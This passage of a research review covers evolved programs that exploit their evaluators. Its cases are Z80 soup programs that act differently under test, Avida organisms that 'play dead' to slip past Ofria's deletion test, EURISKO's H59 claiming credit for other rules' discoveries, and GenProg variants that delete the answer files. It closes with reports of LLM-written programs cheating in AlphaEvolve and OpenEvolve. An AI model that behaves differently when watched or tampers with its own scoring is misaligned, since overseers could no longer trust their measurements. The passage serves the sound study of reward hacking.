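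The result is the number of exactly specified instructions that would be as hard to find by chance as a self-copying program. It fell from 5.8 for programs of 8 instructions to 5.1 for those of 15 and 4.9 for those of 30, because the number of instructions that matter hardly changes with length and a longer program has more places to put them.

Adami and LaBar counted a program as a self-replicator only if its offspring could reproduce too. This excluded many programs that divided into two programs that could not reproduce. The BFF detector uses five successive runs for the same purpose.

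Replicators also tend to have similar code. C G and colleagues linked any two of the 914 replicators that differed by one instruction, which gave 41 separate clusters. The four largest contained nearly three quarters of the replicators. A mutated copy of a replicator is therefore much more likely to be a replicator than a random program is, so the hard part is finding the first one.

### First appearance and takeover

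A replicator that appears may still fail to spread. In each of 200 runs, C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population, let them evolve, and traced the most common program at the end to its ancestor among the 914. One of the same three replicators was the ancestor in 131 runs, about 65%, and most of the 914 never were. Those three also reproduced fastest at the start. All 914 had started in equal numbers, so the successful ones spread because of what happened after they appeared.

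An earlier conclusion about mergers in the BFF soup was wrong because it confused the first appearance of self-copying programs with their takeover of the soup. Knierim and colleagues define a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that no program has copied together before. A merged fragment can later become part of another merger, so the mergers form a tree. A merger's depth is its level in this tree, and its width is the number of different parents that contributed to the fragment.

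According to an earlier claim, limiting the depth and width of this ancestry tree stops replicators from emerging, which would mean that replicators have to be built up in stages from smaller copied pieces. Knierim and colleagues repeated the test with their detector. Their software cancelled any interaction in which a merger exceeded the limit and returned both programs to the soup unchanged.

Even limits as low as two only somewhat slowed the appearance of replicators, though the limits stopped them from taking over. Under the strictest limit, which banned all copying, programs could change only by adding one to a byte or subtracting one from it. Replicators then took much longer to appear, but about 40% of runs produced one within 50 million epochs (rounds of interaction).

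Knierim and colleagues do not trace the mechanism step by step, but the cancellation rule suggests one. A program can become a replicator through small changes that stay within the limit. To spread, it must then copy its whole code onto a partner, which brings together bytes that may never have been copied together before. If that merger exceeds the limit, the software restores the partner, and the same thing happens at the next attempt, so none of the program's copies survive in the soup.

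Compressing the soup would never reveal such a program, or a replicator that appears and soon dies out, but the new detector can find both. Compression detects replicators only when they take over, so it can't be used to measure how often they arise.

### Adding a scored task

None of these soups gave the programs a task. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave more chances to interact to programs that passed a mathematical test, but the programs still had to copy themselves.

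Each program is 32 bytes of Z80 machine code. The 524,288 programs start as random bytes, divided among 32 separate grids of 128 by 128. Each grid, or niche, has its own polynomial for the programs to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear, ten are quadratic and four are cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs must multiply another way, such as by repeated addition.

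In every epoch, each program has a 1 in 64 chance of receiving a new random byte. The software then forms pairs. A program's partner is usually a neighbour on the same grid, but 5% of the time it can come from any niche. Before a pair interacts, the first program takes the test:

1. The software places the program next to 32 blank bytes.
2. It puts a number from 0 to 15 in register D, one of the small storage slots inside the simulated processor.
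3. It runs the program for up to 512 instructions and reads the answer from register E.
4. The program passes if it gives the right answer for three different inputs.

A program that fails has a 0.3 chance of going on to interact with its partner. For a program that passes, the chance is

1.0 − C × k/512,

where k is the average number of instructions it ran during the test and C sets the penalty for running time. With C at its usual value of 0.3, a program that passes but uses all 512 instructions has a 0.7 chance.

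If the interaction goes ahead, the software joins the two programs, runs them as one and splits the result, as in the original soup. Passing the test therefore only gives a program more opportunities to copy itself. A correct program with no copying code leaves no offspring and disappears when a neighbour overwrites it.

### Copiers that displaced the solvers

Programs that could both copy themselves and solve tasks arose repeatedly from random bytes over a million epochs. But the first replicators to spread made the population worse at the tasks.

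Cicala and colleagues call these early replicators Load–Push programs. A load instruction puts two bytes into a register, and a push instruction writes them to an area of memory called the stack. In this set-up, the stack begins at the end of the partner's half and grows backwards. The program has no loop, so it has to repeat the two instructions many times, and this copying code fills all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic.

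As Load–Push programs spread, the number of solved tasks fell. These programs are unintended replicators by this report's definition, because they spread through their ability to copy and did nothing the test rewarded. They lost up to 70% of their interactions for failing the test, but they still spread because their competitors had less effective copying code or none at all.

A second kind of replicator later displaced the first. It used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The shortest version Cicala and colleagues tested sets one register and then runs LDIR. This version takes four bytes and leaves 28 free. A program of this kind could copy itself and also solve a task. The number of solved tasks grew only after LDIR programs began to spread.

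LDIR programs also withstand mutation better. In the four-byte version, a mutation in any of the other 28 bytes does not affect copying, so at least seven out of eight single mutations leave it working. When Cicala and colleagues compared the replicators after one, four and eight mutations, LDIR programs were each time the most likely to still copy themselves perfectly and Load–Push programs the least likely.

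To separate the effect of the tasks from this difference in robustness, they removed the test and let every selected pair interact. LDIR programs still replaced Load–Push programs, but more slowly. The comparison changes two things at once, because without the test every program interacts with a probability of 1.0, not just the successful ones. More interaction should normally speed up the spread of a better replicator, so the slower transition supports their conclusion that the tasks accelerated the replacement.

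They also disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs then evolved a copier based on LDD, which copies one byte at a time and so needs a loop. The example in Cicala and colleagues' robustness test is 11 bytes long. LDD programs spread much more slowly than LDIR programs had. With tasks, they consistently replaced Load–Push programs, but without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after 10 million epochs.

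In some programs, copying became part of the calculation. One program, which evolved to compute n³, copies itself into the blank half of the tape during the test. Its loop then alternates between two instructions in the original and the same two in the copy. Deleting the copying code would stop the program from reproducing and also break the arithmetic.

### Solutions that moved between tasks

Programs needed occasional exchange between niches to solve quadratic and cubic tasks. Without it, they solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. An exchange rate of 5% worked much better than 0% or 50%.

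Cicala and colleagues also tested each of the 32 tasks separately, giving the entire population only that task. Each task then had 32 times as many programs working on it, but these populations solved at most 15 of the easiest tasks. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Programs apparently needed code that had proved useful on other tasks.

To find out where solutions came from, the researchers labeled each lineage with the last solved niche from which it had received material. According to these labels, solutions to harder tasks tended to come from particular easier ones. A training sequence based on one of these common routes worked better than a simple progression from easy to hard. But a label does not prove that the solving code came from the niche it names, because a lineage can pass through a niche and later solve its own task with code from an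 older ancestor or a new mutation.

### Programs that told the test from reproduction

The penalty for running time worked as the researchers intended. They tried eight values of C, from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs at each. As C rose, programs executed fewer instructions during the test (rank correlation −0.61), mainly because they evolved to stop once they had an answer.

In a minority of runs, programs also came to behave differently in the test and in reproduction. Register D contains the input during the test but always starts at zero during reproduction. The input is nonzero for 15 of its 16 possible values. Some programs evolved to check D and stop early only when it was nonzero, so they finished quickly in the test but kept running when they had a partner to overwrite.

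Cicala and colleagues detected this by taking programs that gave a correct answer and running each one twice, once with the input in D and once with zero in D. Programs that stopped only when D held the input became more common as the penalty increased. The correlation across the 800 runs was weak, at 0.21, but unlikely to be due to chance.

Other programs used D to decide whether to copy themselves. Copying during the test only adds to the running time, because the software discards the blank half of the tape afterwards. In two programs that the researchers analysed, one for n² and one for n² + n, the processor reads the two bytes of the LDIR instruction as part of a longer instruction that loads a number from memory when D is not zero. When D is zero, the program jumps back to a slightly different starting point, where the processor reads the same two bytes as LDIR and copies the program.

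Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 instructions. At the usual penalty, that raises the chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points. By the formula for perfect copying given earlier, a trait with a 2% to 3% advantage would still grow from 1% of a population to half in about 160 to 230 rounds, and these runs lasted a million epochs. D-dependent code may have remained uncommon because it first had to arise and then survive mutation.

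These programs still calculate the right answer, and the penalty rewarded using less computation in the test, so they are not clear evaluator exploits. But an experimenter can no longer use their running time in the test to judge how long they run when they reproduce. Avida organisms had also evolved to recognise a test, with more serious consequences for the experimenter.

The cue came from how the researchers set up the processor. They could have removed it by putting numbers from the same range into D in both phases. Programs might then have found another cue, because the second half of the tape is blank at the start of every test but normally contains a program during an interaction.

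### The same tasks with built-in copying

In a final control, Cicala and colleagues had the software copy the programs. Whenever a pair interacted, the software overwrote the second program with an exact copy of the first, and it discarded any changes a program made to itself during the test. The tasks, niches and rules for passing stayed the same. The researchers ran each version 2,000 times.

| Tasks | Runs that solved them, programs copy themselves | Runs that solved them, built-in copying |
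|---|---|---|
| Linear | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Built-in copying left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic and removed copying errors. For example, one program that computed n + 1 needed three bytes and three steps, while one that also had to copy itself used nine bytes and 15 steps.

When programs had to copy themselves, solutions to a given task came from a wider range of niches. This was true at every mutation rate the researchers tried, so a higher rate of random change does not explain it. The greater variety did not lead to more tasks being solved.

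Built-in copying also removes the advantage of the Load–Push programs. A program that fails the test still has a 0.3 chance of replacing its partner, but having its own copying code cannot improve that chance. Programs in this version run only during the test, so they have no separate reproduction phase in which to behave differently.

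## How Avida organisms hid their replication rate from a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every new mutant in isolation and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Replication in the population sped up anyway, because some programs evolved to behave differently in the test.

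### Separate processors and memories

Avida takes much of its design from Tierra. In the original version, which Adami and Brown describe in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, each program occupies one cell of a grid. A new program replaces the oldest one in its parent's immediate neighbourhood, so a successful type has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. In Tierra, a birth anywhere in memory can lead to a death anywhere else.

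Each program has its own simulated processor, which experimenters can speed up as a reward. Adami and Brown wanted programs that could add. They gave each program an average of 30 units of processor time per turn. A program earned 7 extra units for an instruction that read or wrote a number, 30 for repeating the last number it had read, and 100 for writing the sum of two numbers it had read. It could earn each reward up to three times. The average across all programs stayed at 30 however much they earned, so a program without these abilities got less time as others acquired them.

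Later experiments usually reward logic operations on 32-bit numbers, which are strings of 32 ones and zeros. NOT, for example, turns every one into a zero and every zero into a one. Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna (2023) explain in *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* that a program's output must match the result of the operation to earn the reward. The software does not check how the program produced it. Avida's developers originally used 16-bit numbers, but some programs evolved to guess at random, because guessing often took less time than calculating. The developers fixed this by switching to 32 bits.

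By default, an Avida program cannot read, change or run anything outside its own memory, so parasites like Tierra's cannot reproduce.

Researchers who wanted parasites in Avida therefore had to add them. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) credits Luis Zaman with introducing them. His parasites usually take 80% of their host's processor time. According to Fortuna and colleagues, a parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic tasks, so hosts can evolve resistance by changing which tasks they perform. ISAL reports that parasites increased host diversity, as Ray's parasite had seemed to do in Tierra, and also increased the complexity that hosts eventually reached.

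Separate memories don't stop a program from behaving differently when an experimenter measures it.

### A test for every mutant

Ofria was studying how programs evolve to cope with high mutation rates. The programs can adapt by performing rewarded tasks, which makes them faster, or by becoming robust, so that fewer mutations harm them.

Robustness to mutation can matter more than replication speed. In a 2001 Avida experiment, Claus Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and the slower program always won when the rate was high enough.

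To study robustness separately, Ofria had to keep programs from getting faster. Lehman and colleagues describe the procedure he used:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

There was no need to delete slow or dead mutants, since they would leave few or no offspring anyway.

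Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment gave every mutant the same input numbers, and that programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. The rule removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so mutants that appeared unable to replicate passed the test. In the population, they received other numbers, performed the rewarded tasks and copied themselves faster than their parents.

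An earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005) reports that the programs stopped processing numbers in the test, not that they stopped replicating. Such a program would still copy itself in the test, but without the extra speed it gains from performing tasks. Either behaviour would get a mutant past the rule, and the population may have contained both.

Both accounts rely on Ofria's recollection. Neither gives the number of runs, the replication rates or the code of an evolved program, so this is a first-hand anecdote rather than a replicated experiment. Lehman and colleagues also chose it for a collection of surprising results, so it can't show how often such behaviour evolves.

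### How inputs can change what a program does

The evidence for the mechanism is better. Some Avida instructions skip the next instruction or jump to another part of the program, depending on the numbers stored in the processor. Input numbers can therefore change which code runs.

In *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna (2022) measured how common this is by running 512,000 programs of 100 instructions each in 1,000 environments. There were 1,000 programs for every possible combination of nine logic tasks, and each environment had its own fixed sequence of random inputs.

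Only 55% of the programs performed the same tasks in every environment where they could replicate. In most of the others, the same instructions ran each time but the outputs matched different logic operations. For 16% of all the programs, both the tasks and the instructions that ran depended on the inputs. About 15% were unable to replicate in at least one environment.

Fortuna sampled these programs at random and did not evolve them to evade a test. Programs that replicate on most inputs but fail on a particular set are evidently common enough to arise and be selected. The exact percentages may not apply to an evolving population, because he sampled every combination of tasks equally.

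Ortega and colleagues describe a program in their database that performs one combination of tasks in six of the first eight environments, a different combination in another, and no tasks in the eighth. A test that always used the eighth environment's inputs would show the program earning no rewards.

In Ofria's experiment, the test removed mutants that replicated quickly on the test's inputs, while competition in the population favoured programs that replicated quickly on other inputs. Programs that were slow in the test and fast outside it therefore passed the test and had an advantage in the population. They were unintended replicators because they spread by getting past the retention rule that Ofria had written to stop them.

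Without the test, this difference in behaviour would have brought no benefit, because a program that performed the tasks on every input would have done at least as well, and probably better. Fortuna found that programs often run more instructions per copy when their inputs change which instructions run. Among programs whose tasks varied with the inputs, those whose instructions also varied ran about 1,967 instructions per copy, compared with 986 for the rest. A simple check for one number might add far fewer instructions, but it would still add some.

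Mutation and selection are enough to explain the result, although Ofria told Discover that the programs had said "Let's play dead", as if they knew that something was coming to kill them. A program needed no foresight or information about the test's purpose. It survived the test if its instructions produced different behaviour on the test's numbers. The Z80 programs that distinguished a test from reproduction evolved in a similar way.

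### Why random test inputs were not enough

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population, so that programs could no longer recognise the test by its numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because programs evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

A program with no random-number generator can still act randomly by relying on its random inputs. For example, it might perform a task only when the last bit of an input is 1, which happens half the time. On average, it behaves the same in the test as in the population, but the test is brief, so the program may not perform the task during it.

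Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p, and the test deletes it if it performs the task there. It passes with probability 1 − p. Once in the population, it performs the task and benefits with probability p. If the two occasions are independent, the chance of both passing and benefiting is

p(1 − p).

| Chance of performing the task, p | Chance of passing the test | Chance of passing and then benefiting |
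|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The derivative of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/2, so a program does best by performing the task half the time. Lehman and colleagues also use 50% in their example.

More tests would reduce the problem but not remove it. If a mutant had to pass k independent tests, its chance of passing them all and then benefiting would be p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). With ten tests, the maximum chance falls from 25% to about 3.5%, and selection would favour programs that perform the task less often, with p = 1/11.

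This calculation covers only one later opportunity to benefit. In Ofria's experiment, a surviving program could go on reproducing, but each new mutation among its descendants led to another test. To include this, suppose that performing the task increases copying speed by a fraction b, that a share u of offspring carry a new mutation, and that these mutations leave p unchanged. Suppose also that the test still deletes any mutant that performs the task there. Compared with programs that never perform the task, carriers make 1 + bp times as many copies and lose a share up of them to the test. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by

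(1 + bp)(1 − up).

If the task doubles copying speed (b = 1) and half the offspring are mutants (u = 0.5), this factor is again greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.125. The trait would then grow from 1% to more than half of the population in about 40 rounds. With p = 1, the factor would be 1 because the deletions would cancel the whole gain in speed.

For other values of b and u, the best p can be higher or lower than 1/2. No value of p helps unless b is greater than u. A small speed bonus is therefore not worth the risk when most offspring are mutants, but a large one can be.

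### Measuring replication in the population itself

Ofria and Wilke (2004) describe Avida as a platform that gives researchers detailed control over their experiments. A year later, Ofria told Discover that he could control anything he wanted in Avida, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". Lehman and colleagues report that he eventually found a way to stop the organisms from adapting.

He solved this by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the live population. The system deleted, in real time, any program that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Performing a task only half the time no longer helped, because the system now measured the extra copying speed this brought. A program could still avoid deletion by replicating slowly, but then it gained no advantage over its competitors.

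This worked because Ofria could measure replication rate directly while the programs reproduced, and because he wanted to prevent all improvement in it. An experimenter who wants programs to get better at a task can't delete every one that outperforms its ancestors.

Comparing programs with their ancestors, not only their parents, may also have helped. Lehman and colleagues don't say how small an increase in replication rate the system could detect. If it missed increases of 1% and compared each program only with its parent, a lineage could become 2.7 times as fast after 100 such increases. Comparing programs with an ancestor from the start of the experiment would reveal the change much sooner.

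## Programs that corrupted their own scores in EURISKO and GenProg

The Avida programs in Ofria's experiment behaved differently during a test, but they could not alter the test or its records. In two other systems, evolving code could alter them. In EURISKO, from the early 1980s, a rule raised its own score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. In GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers.

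### Rules that change other rules

Douglas Lenat's earlier program, AM, had rediscovered arithmetic using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the share of AM's new concepts that were useful later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics had to develop along with the concepts, and he wrote EURISKO at Stanford to try this.

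EURISKO stores each concept as a list of labelled slots. It stores heuristics in the same way, so one heuristic can modify another or create a new one. Lenat's 1983 account of the program, *EURISKO*, describes two of these slots. One holds the concept's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflects how useful it has been. The other names its creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it.

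When several rules apply to a task, their Worth helps determine which one EURISKO prefers. A successful rule can also lead to new, more general versions of itself, because one heuristic recommends trying to generalise anything that has often worked.

Lenat describes one such offspring. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so EURISKO made a more general version by replacing an AND with an OR in the condition that decides whether H12 might be relevant. The new version met its condition much more often but turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, one of which prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. At first, EURISKO had only some chance of following each new heuristic and recorded how well it did, and the one about AND and OR became permanent.

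### A rule that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see what made it so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

Lenat does not give the formula for worth, but his description implies these steps:

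1. Another rule produces a conjecture.
2. EURISKO gives the conjecture a high worth.
3. H59 adds its own name to the list of discoverers.
4. EURISKO raises the worth of H59, as it would for a rule that had really helped.

In Johnson's slightly different account, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest worth and wrote its own name in their creator slots. In both accounts, the rule discovered nothing, and it gained more when the other rules did well.

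H59 is an evaluator exploit, but neither account mentions any descendants, so there is no evidence that it was a replicator. It could have become one if EURISKO had generalised H59 as it did H12, because the new version might also have claimed credit.

Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't say exactly what he protected, which matters because H59 needed to change only the record of discoverers used to calculate worth. Protecting the calculation alone would have left the exploit working.

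Other rules misused their access without gaining from it. One rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that EURISKO should eliminate them. Because this rule was machine-made too, it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated. Johnson also mentions rules that did little except trigger themselves repeatedly, trapping the program in an infinite loop. H59 lasted longer because it caused no visible trouble and its high worth looked like success.

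The evidence is thin because Lenat was the only person who saw it happen. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* says that Lenat also kept the source code to himself and left technical details out of his papers. The code has since turned up in public archives, and seveno4's repository *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it on Medley Interlisp. H59 arose during a run, so it may not be in the recovered code, but someone could now run the program many times and count how often credit-claiming rules appear.

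### Loopholes in a wargame

EURISKO's best-known success, in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, involved loopholes of a different kind. Each player designed a fleet of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 parameters, and the rules took up more than 100 pages. Lenat entered the rules as 146 concepts. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

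After about every 12 hours of running EURISKO, Lenat removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the result and EURISKO 40%. The fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, under changed rules, again in 1982.

Lenat says EURISKO found unrealistic loopholes in the rules but few insights into real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

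Another loophole emerged by accident in a simulated battle, when a fleet had lost everything except a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. EURISKO began to include such a ship in its fleets. The rules also let damaged ships withdraw for repair, so a losing player could leave the tiny ship in front, repair all the others and start the battle again. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered.

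These designs did well because the rules were a poor model of combat, and they never changed the rules or the record of who had won. Whether they count as evaluator exploits depends on whose purpose the score served. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the simulated battles measured that well. The organisers presumably wanted plausible fleets, and they responded by prohibiting repairs. The new rules also had loopholes, which EURISKO's 1982 fleet exploited. Johnson reports that after that win, the organisers said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again.

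The two kinds of exploit need different fixes. The organisers had to write better rules, while Lenat had to stop his heuristics from changing the records that determined their worth.

### Evolving repairs for faulty programs

GenProg starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It creates variants by deleting, copying or rearranging the program's existing code, and by combining parts of two variants. The surrounding software copies the variants that pass the most tests. A run succeeds when a variant passes every test. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, recall that relying on tests instead of a formal specification was controversial at first. The practice is now standard in the field, including for repairs written by machine-learning systems.

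*Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) gives typical settings for a version that works on low-level code. Each run used a population of 40 variants and lasted at most ten generations. The original program usually came with five tests that it passed and one that it failed because of the bug. A variant's score was a weighted sum of the tests it passed, and the test that the original failed generally counted for more.

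Six tests leave most of a program's behaviour unchecked, and deletion is one of GenProg's basic mutations. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes a repair of nullhttpd, a small web server. Attackers could remotely exploit a flaw in how it handled POST requests, which send data to a server. The five ordinary tests covered actions such as fetching a page. GenProg deleted the POST function, which removed the flaw and passed every test. With a sixth ordinary test, it produced a good repair.

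A repair that removes a function may still be worth using when a server is under attack and no engineer is available. Le Goues and colleagues describe one that closed a security hole in PHP, a language for web pages, but also stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. They tested the repair on 12,000 past PHP requests, and the share with a changed response was not statistically different from zero.

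### Broken programs that passed their tests

Other results were useless. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input.

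In a different project, the evaluator limited each program's processor time to stop infinite loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time and so never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would catch them. Schulte and colleagues set an eight-second limit of this kind after some of their mutated programs caused the assembler (the tool that turns low-level code into a runnable file) to stall indefinitely.

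Errors in the surrounding software can also give failing programs passing scores. When a program ends, the operating system reports how it ended as a number, with different bits for different kinds of failure. PHP's own test software and the GenProg code that called it interpreted those bits differently. As a result, the evaluator recorded crashes as passes, and GenProg evolved a program that always crashed.

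Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test. Such programs can pass many ordinary tests. For example, an empty program passes a test that only requires it to finish within ten seconds, or one that only checks that the output lacks a forbidden phrase. A programmer fixing a bug would rarely submit an empty program, so people who write tests for each other have little reason to guard against one.

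### The deleted target files

The deleted answer files come from another GenProg experiment, in which the evaluator compared each program's output with their contents. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted the files, and that without them the comparison gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

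In Weimer's slightly different version, the program deleted the trusted output and printed nothing. If the comparison treated a missing file as an empty one, the deletion would have helped only programs that printed nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite a paper by Schulte and colleagues for the incident, but it describes the system and not the deletion, so it can't settle whether other programs benefited. The discussion below assumes they did, as Lehman and colleagues report.

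Schulte and colleagues ran their variants in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps dangerous code away from the real one. The virtual machine does not protect the target files if they are also inside it.

The deletion differs from the other exploits in who gained from it. An empty list improved the score only of the program that returned it, and H59 raised only its own worth. Selection can act on a private gain of this kind. GenProg chooses parents by tournament, which in Schulte and colleagues' experiments meant picking three variants at random and keeping the best. If a fraction p of the population carries an exploit that beats every other score, the carriers' expected share of the next set of parents is

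1 − (1 − p)³,

because a carrier wins whenever the three include at least one. Starting from one variant in 40, the expected share grows to about 7%, 20%, 50% and 87% in four rounds. This assumes that the search continues, that mutation doesn't break the exploit and that the first carrier isn't lost by chance.

Deleting the target files corrupts the evaluation of every variant. If every variant has a perfect score, tournament selection is random, and the expected share of programs with the deletion code stays at one in 40. The code could still spread through the whole population by chance. In a simple model of random copying, this happens one time in 40 and, when it does, takes about 80 rounds on average, far longer than the ten-round limit.

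### What selection can do when scores are equal

In the round when the files are deleted, programs already tested keep their real scores, so they lose to the program that deleted the files and to every program tested after it. Selection in that round therefore favours programs for their place in the testing queue, which their offspring do not inherit.

After that, selection can no longer favour good repairs over bad ones. It can still remove programs that fail for reasons unrelated to the missing files. In Schulte and colleagues' system, for example, a variant scored zero if the software could not turn it into a runnable file. Selection would therefore keep favouring programs whose offspring usually run, whatever those offspring compute, and harmful changes to the rest of the program would build up.

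Lehman and colleagues describe a related effect in early experiments with working evaluators. Evolved programs kept growing because they filled up with code that did nothing. Most mutations are harmful, but a mutation in useless code does no damage, so the longest programs had the most offspring that still worked. The growth eventually slowed the experiments greatly. It also made improvement harder, because fewer mutations changed what a program did.

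Restoring the target files before each test could make the problem worse. A program that deleted them would still score perfectly, but its peers would get their real scores instead of sharing the benefit. The deletion code could then spread. The evaluator needs to keep the files where the programs cannot reach them, or restore them after a program has run and before comparing its output with them.

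GenProg's stopping rule limits the spread of any exploit that earns a perfect score. In the pseudocode in *Automated Repair of Binary and Assembly Programs for Cooperating Embedded Devices* (Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2013), the software scores a whole generation and, if any variant has the maximum score, stops and returns that variant. The empty-list program would end the search before it had any offspring, so the user would receive a broken program, but no unintended replicator would have spread.

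After a deletion, several variants may tie for the maximum score, and the software might return one that never touched the files. Someone reading its code could tell that it was broken but not how it had passed. Finding the cause would require a record of what every variant in that generation did, including the discarded ones.

An exploit that raises the score without reaching the maximum has more time to spread, because the search continues and breeds from it. So does any exploit in a search with no maximum score, such as a search for ever denser packings.

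### What a collection of anecdotes can show

The GenProg exploits became widely known through a collection of 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues released in 2018. They chose the stories from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

The collection has four groups of stories. In the first, the fitness function rewarded something its designers did not want, and in the second, evolution exposed bugs in software or hardware. The third group covers valid solutions that were better than expected, and the fourth covers similarities to biology, so not all 32 stories are about exploits. In one story from the third group, a six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, which the researchers thought was impossible. The robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

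Errors in simulated physics caused several of the exploits. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few. In one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the added energy made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers increased damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

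In a second case, William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and used the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. Evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next run again found very low energies by violating a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

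Stories like these show that evolution can find such errors and has done so in unrelated projects. Lehman and colleagues go further and conclude from the number and variety of their examples that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". That may well be true, but the collection can't establish it, because nobody knows how many experiments the stories came from. If each of the 90 submissions described one experiment, they could represent one in 100 experiments if 9,000 were run, or one in 10,000 if 900,000 were run. The ratio of 32 to 90 reflects only how selective the editors were.

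The missing cases could make an estimate of how often exploits occur too high or too low, and these errors need not cancel out. Researchers whose experiments went as planned had nothing to send in, which makes exploits look more frequent than they are. But exploits also go uncounted because many researchers fix a bug and never mention it, some exploits are too dull for a collection of surprises, and others have not been noticed.

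Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they are surprised. A survey would include people with nothing odd to report, but it would miss exploits that nobody detected. A better way to measure the rate of exploits would be to define an exploit in advance, repeat the same experiment many times and inspect every successful program, including those that look normal. Even then, the rate would apply only to that evaluator. With nullhttpd, for example, adding one test was enough to produce a good repair instead of one that deleted a function.

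## Cheating in program search with language models

GenProg could only delete, copy or rearrange existing code. In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on it, a language model writes each change, so a single edit can introduce new code. Both systems still use scores to select which programs have offspring, and users of both have found programs that cheat. In one set of experiments, programs using the same cheat filled the top of the archive.

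### How the two systems work

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share the loop described earlier, in which a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs and an evaluator scores the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) explains that in both systems the software builds a prompt from the parent's code, the problem description and instructions for improving the program, and the model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with.

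Both systems divide their programs among several "islands", which evolve separately so that one early success doesn't dominate the whole population. The software periodically copies the best programs from each island to its neighbours.

OpenEvolve also sorts the programs in each island's archive into cells by code length and by how much they differ from other programs. A new program can enter a cell only if the cell is empty or the program already there has a lower score. This keeps some unusual programs that would be discarded if all programs competed directly on score.

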